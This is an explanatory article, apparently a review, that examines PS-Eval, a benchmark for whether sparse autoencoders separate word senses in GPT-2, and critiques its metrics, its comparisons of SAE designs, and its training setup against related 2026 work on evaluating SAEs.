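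They also tested three SAEs released by other researchers. The one for GPT-2 Small reached 66%, with a recall of 94% and a specificity of only 38%. The SAEs for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B scored 51% and 52%, no better than guessing. Gemma is a much stronger language model than GPT-2, and Minegishi and colleagues say that a model's ability and the quality of its SAE should be treated as independent. They suggest tuning SAEs separately for each model. The three SAEs also came from different layers, and the Pythia SAE's name suggests that it was trained on attention outputs, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

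### Does ReLU beat the newer designs?

TopK and JumpReLU are alternatives to plain ReLU. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to 0, while JumpReLU sets every activation below a positive threshold to 0. Their developers wanted SAEs to rebuild hidden states more accurately with the same number of active features. On PS-Eval, ReLU had the best F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. Minegishi and colleagues take this to suggest that improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity doesn't necessarily produce features with clearer meanings.

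The ranking of the other two designs depends on the use of F1. PS-Eval has equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, so the published precision and recall also determine the other scores:

specificity = 1 − recall × (1/precision − 1)

accuracy = (recall + specificity)/2

The last two columns of this table come from that calculation for layer 4. The JumpReLU versions learn their thresholds during training, and the table lists their starting values.

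| SAE | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.762 | 0.53 | 72% |
| JumpReLU, 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.00 | 50% |
| JumpReLU, 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.659 | 0.01 | 49% |
| TopK, k = 384 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.655 | 0.73 | 67% |
| TopK, k = 192 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.617 | 0.31 | 53% |

The JumpReLU SAEs had the same top feature for both sentences in nearly every pair, whatever the label. Their accuracy was no better than guessing, while TopK with k = 384 got 67% of the pairs right. The JumpReLU SAEs still had a higher F1 than that TopK SAE. TopK's advantage in accuracy mostly disappeared in layer 6, where it got 52% of the pairs right and JumpReLU with the higher threshold got 48%. ReLU had the highest accuracy and F1 in both layers.

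The 72% for ReLU doesn't match the 65.9% in the results for expansion ratios, though both should come from the same default settings. They may come from different training runs, and if so, scores can vary by about six points between runs.

The SAEs also differed in their average number of active features, with 531 for the ReLU SAE and 729 and 831 for the two JumpReLU SAEs. The last figure is higher than the hidden state's 768 dimensions, so that SAE was hardly sparse. A fair comparison of the designs would match the number of active features.

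### Depth, attention and the limits of specificity

Specificity began to improve around layer 6 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the meaning of an ambiguous word gradually, and that deeper layers distinguish meanings better. They also trained separate SAEs on three kinds of vector from layer 4: the attention output, the feedforward network (MLP) output, and the residual stream, the running sum to which both outputs are added. The SAE trained on attention output had much higher specificity than the other two but a lower F1. The researchers take this as evidence that attention helps to distinguish a word's meanings.

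Specificity can't support either conclusion by itself, as one of their own checks makes clear. Minegishi and colleagues calculated the scores of an SAE whose top feature is random. Its top features almost never match, so its specificity is practically 1, the highest possible value. Its recall is close to 0 and its accuracy is 50%. (They put the chance of a match at about 1 in 300 million by counting pairs of different features. It should be 1 in 24,576, but this hardly changes the scores.)

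Anything that makes top features less consistent therefore raises specificity. Deeper layers might do this without separating senses any better. The SAEs reconstructed these layers' hidden states less accurately and used more features, so more features could rank first.

In the published scores, the ReLU SAE's specificity rose from about 0.53 at layer 4 to 0.61 at layer 6, but its recall fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Accuracy stayed almost the same, at 72% and 71%. The top features matched less often for both "different" and "same" pairs, so the increase in specificity isn't evidence that GPT-2 separates senses better in later layers, though other experiments do suggest that it does.

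The result for attention has the same weakness. Attention draws on the other words in the sentence, so two differently worded sentences about river banks could easily have different top features there, which would lower recall and raise specificity.

Minegishi and colleagues warn against interpreting specificity alone and recommend considering all the scores together. For anyone who wants to optimise a single score, they recommend accuracy or F1. Accuracy is the safer of the two, because both the random SAE and one with a constant top feature get only 50%. With F1, only the random one scores poorly.

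### Distances between features and between hidden states

For pairs with different meanings, Minegishi and colleagues also compared the cosine distance between the two hidden states with the distance between the two lists of SAE features. The hidden states were close together, and the features were much further apart. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty distinguishing the meanings and that the SAE disentangles them.

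An SAE can make a difference between two uses of a word more visible. But its encoder computes the features from the hidden state alone, so if the features for the two uses differ, the hidden states must have differed too.

Suppose the hidden state for a money use of "bank" is (100, 1) and for a river use is (100, −1). The second coordinate already separates the two senses perfectly, but the cosine distance between the states is only 0.0002 because they share the large first coordinate. An encoder with one feature for a positive second coordinate and another for a negative one turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine distance of 1.

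Hidden states are normally close together because of anisotropy, and an SAE removes part of their shared direction by subtracting **b**_dec before encoding. Two sparse lists of features can also be far apart simply because few features are active in both. Two river uses of "bank" might be far apart for these reasons too, so the comparison needs pairs in which the word has the same meaning. If the features increased the distance equally for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, they would separate senses no better than the hidden states do.

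A better argument for sparsity is that an SAE trained with λ set to 0, which removes the penalty on activity, did worse than a sparse one on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. The biggest difference was in recall. Larger distances alone can't explain this, because the comparison includes both pairs where the word has the same meaning and pairs where it doesn't.

### What the most active feature represents

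PS-Eval assumes that the top feature reflects the word's meaning. To check this, Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to see which next tokens the top feature's direction made more likely. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the list included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, it included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". When they gave both lists to GPT-4 in a preliminary experiment, it answered that the two meanings were different.

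Their other two examples are less convincing. In "The ball was already emptying out before the fire alarm sounded", the "ball" is a dance, but the most likely tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". Minegishi and colleagues link "park", further down the list, to a social gathering, but it also completes "ballpark". This feature seems to predict how the spelling continues. In the other example, someone saves family photographs in a drawer. The list for "save" includes "Cache", which they interpret as saving data in the technical sense, although the sentence has nothing to do with computers.

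The PS-Eval paper acknowledges that the strongest feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggests comparing the whole distribution of active features instead. An average of 531 features are active for each hidden state, so using only the strongest one discards almost all of the SAE's output.

The rule can penalise an SAE that works as intended. In the invented example from earlier, the SAE represents "bank" in a sentence about a loan as 5 times a feature for the word plus 3 times a feature for finance. If it represents "bank" in a sentence about a river as 5 times the same word feature plus 3 times a river feature, each feature has one clear meaning and the senses are easy to tell apart. But the word feature is the top feature in both sentences, so PS-Eval counts the pair as a failure.

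Real SAEs have features that respond to a word in both its senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that 18–32% of the features active for ambiguous words in GPT-2, and 19–36% in Pythia 410M, did not distinguish the word's senses. Using an SAE with four times as many features made almost no difference. One GPT-2 feature, automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". If such a feature were often the strongest, PS-Eval would give high recall and low specificity, as it does for the open GPT-2 SAE, but nobody has checked whether this is the reason.

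The paper interprets these results as a failure of SAEs to separate senses. It also accepts that neurons active for all senses probably represent the word before the model has resolved its meaning. SAE features that do the same would not be a problem if other features marked the sense. Units that hardly distinguish senses individually may also do so together. On a test with 20 ambiguous words, a classifier using GPT-2's "sense-blind" neurons chose the right sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% for all neurons and 89.8% for the most selective ones. Some of that 83.6% may come from guessing each word's most common sense.

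### Training on the test's own text

Minegishi and colleagues trained their default SAEs on text from WiC, so an SAE may have been tested on sentences it was trained on. Training did not use the labels, but the SAE's features could still have become specialised for those sentences. WiC has only about 15,000 contexts, many of them a few words long, while training ran for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 8,192. If the batch size counts hidden states, the SAE was trained on each context thousands of times.

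They chose this set-up because earlier work had left it unclear whether an SAE should learn from text like the test data or from general text. They also trained SAEs on RedPajama, a large collection of general text. These had higher recall and lower precision than the SAEs trained on WiC, so the training text affects the result. But it can't be the only source of the scores, because the open GPT-2 SAE matched the best accuracy in the tests of expansion ratio, and it presumably never trained on WiC in particular.

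### Other ways of measuring separation

In 2026, researchers proposed a measure that uses the strength of every feature's activity. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, asked how clearly a feature's activations differ between k concepts, such as nouns and verbs or news about sport and business. Let pᵢ be the distribution of the feature's activations for concept i, M the average of those distributions, and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The feature's score is

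D = √(JSD/log₂ k), where JSD = H(M) − (H(p₁) + … + H(pₖ))/k

A score of 0 means that the feature behaves identically for all concepts, and 1 means that its activations never overlap. On four news topics, the average score was 0.37 for neurons in Gemma 2 2B, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same on all five datasets.

This supports the claim that larger SAEs separate concepts better, but the concepts were parts of speech, kinds of name, topics and emotions, not word senses. The score also favours sparse features, because any feature active for only one concept gets 1. A feature active on a single input in the whole dataset would therefore count as perfectly separated, so, as with PS-Eval's specificity, a feature can seem to have a clear meaning just because it is rarely active.

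Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether the separation has practical effects. They weakened each activation in proportion to how typical it was of one concept, and measured how much this reduced the model's accuracy on that concept compared with the others. This was more selective with SAE features than with the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched off whole features instead, SAEs were more selective in only 19 of 40. The same kind of experiment with word senses would test more than PS-Eval does, because it would measure effects on the model's behavior.

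### Stronger baselines and more reliable scores

PS-Eval's random SAE is a weak baseline because its top feature has no connection with the input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a harder one. They fixed some parts of an SAE at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest as usual. On standard tests, these SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones:

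| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts a feature's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They did not run PS-Eval, but a partly random SAE might do well on it too. Even when an encoder's weights are fixed at random, two hidden states that are close together will often share a top feature. The SAE would then roughly sort pairs by how close their hidden states are, and a tuned cosine cut-off on BERT's vectors already gets about 65% on WiC. So accuracies of around 66% on PS-Eval don't establish that the SAEs learned features for word senses. Running a partly random SAE and a cosine cut-off on the same 1,112 pairs would show how much the learned features add.

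Scores can also be unreliable for ranking SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. PS-Eval isn't part of SAEBench, so the results don't apply to it directly.

Two of the six measures failed basic checks. Both switch off the features most closely linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes. With 500 features switched off, scores on both fell as the SAEs received more training. Chanin also built artificial data whose true features were known. An SAE that used exactly those features scored lower on one of the measures than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

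Even the better measures were unreliable at detecting small differences. Chanin trained four similar versions of one SAE design, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured how well the SAE reconstructed its input. The most reliable of the six measures uses 113 datasets, while an older version of the same test uses five.

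PS-Eval draws on a single dataset, and its comparison of ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK used three random starting points. ReLU's lead over the other designs is large enough that it may well hold in further tests, but a difference of one or two points between expansion ratios could come from the starting point alone. Researchers could apply Chanin's training check to PS-Eval by scoring an SAE at intervals during training. If accuracy didn't rise as the SAE improved, the score would be measuring something other than the quality of its features.
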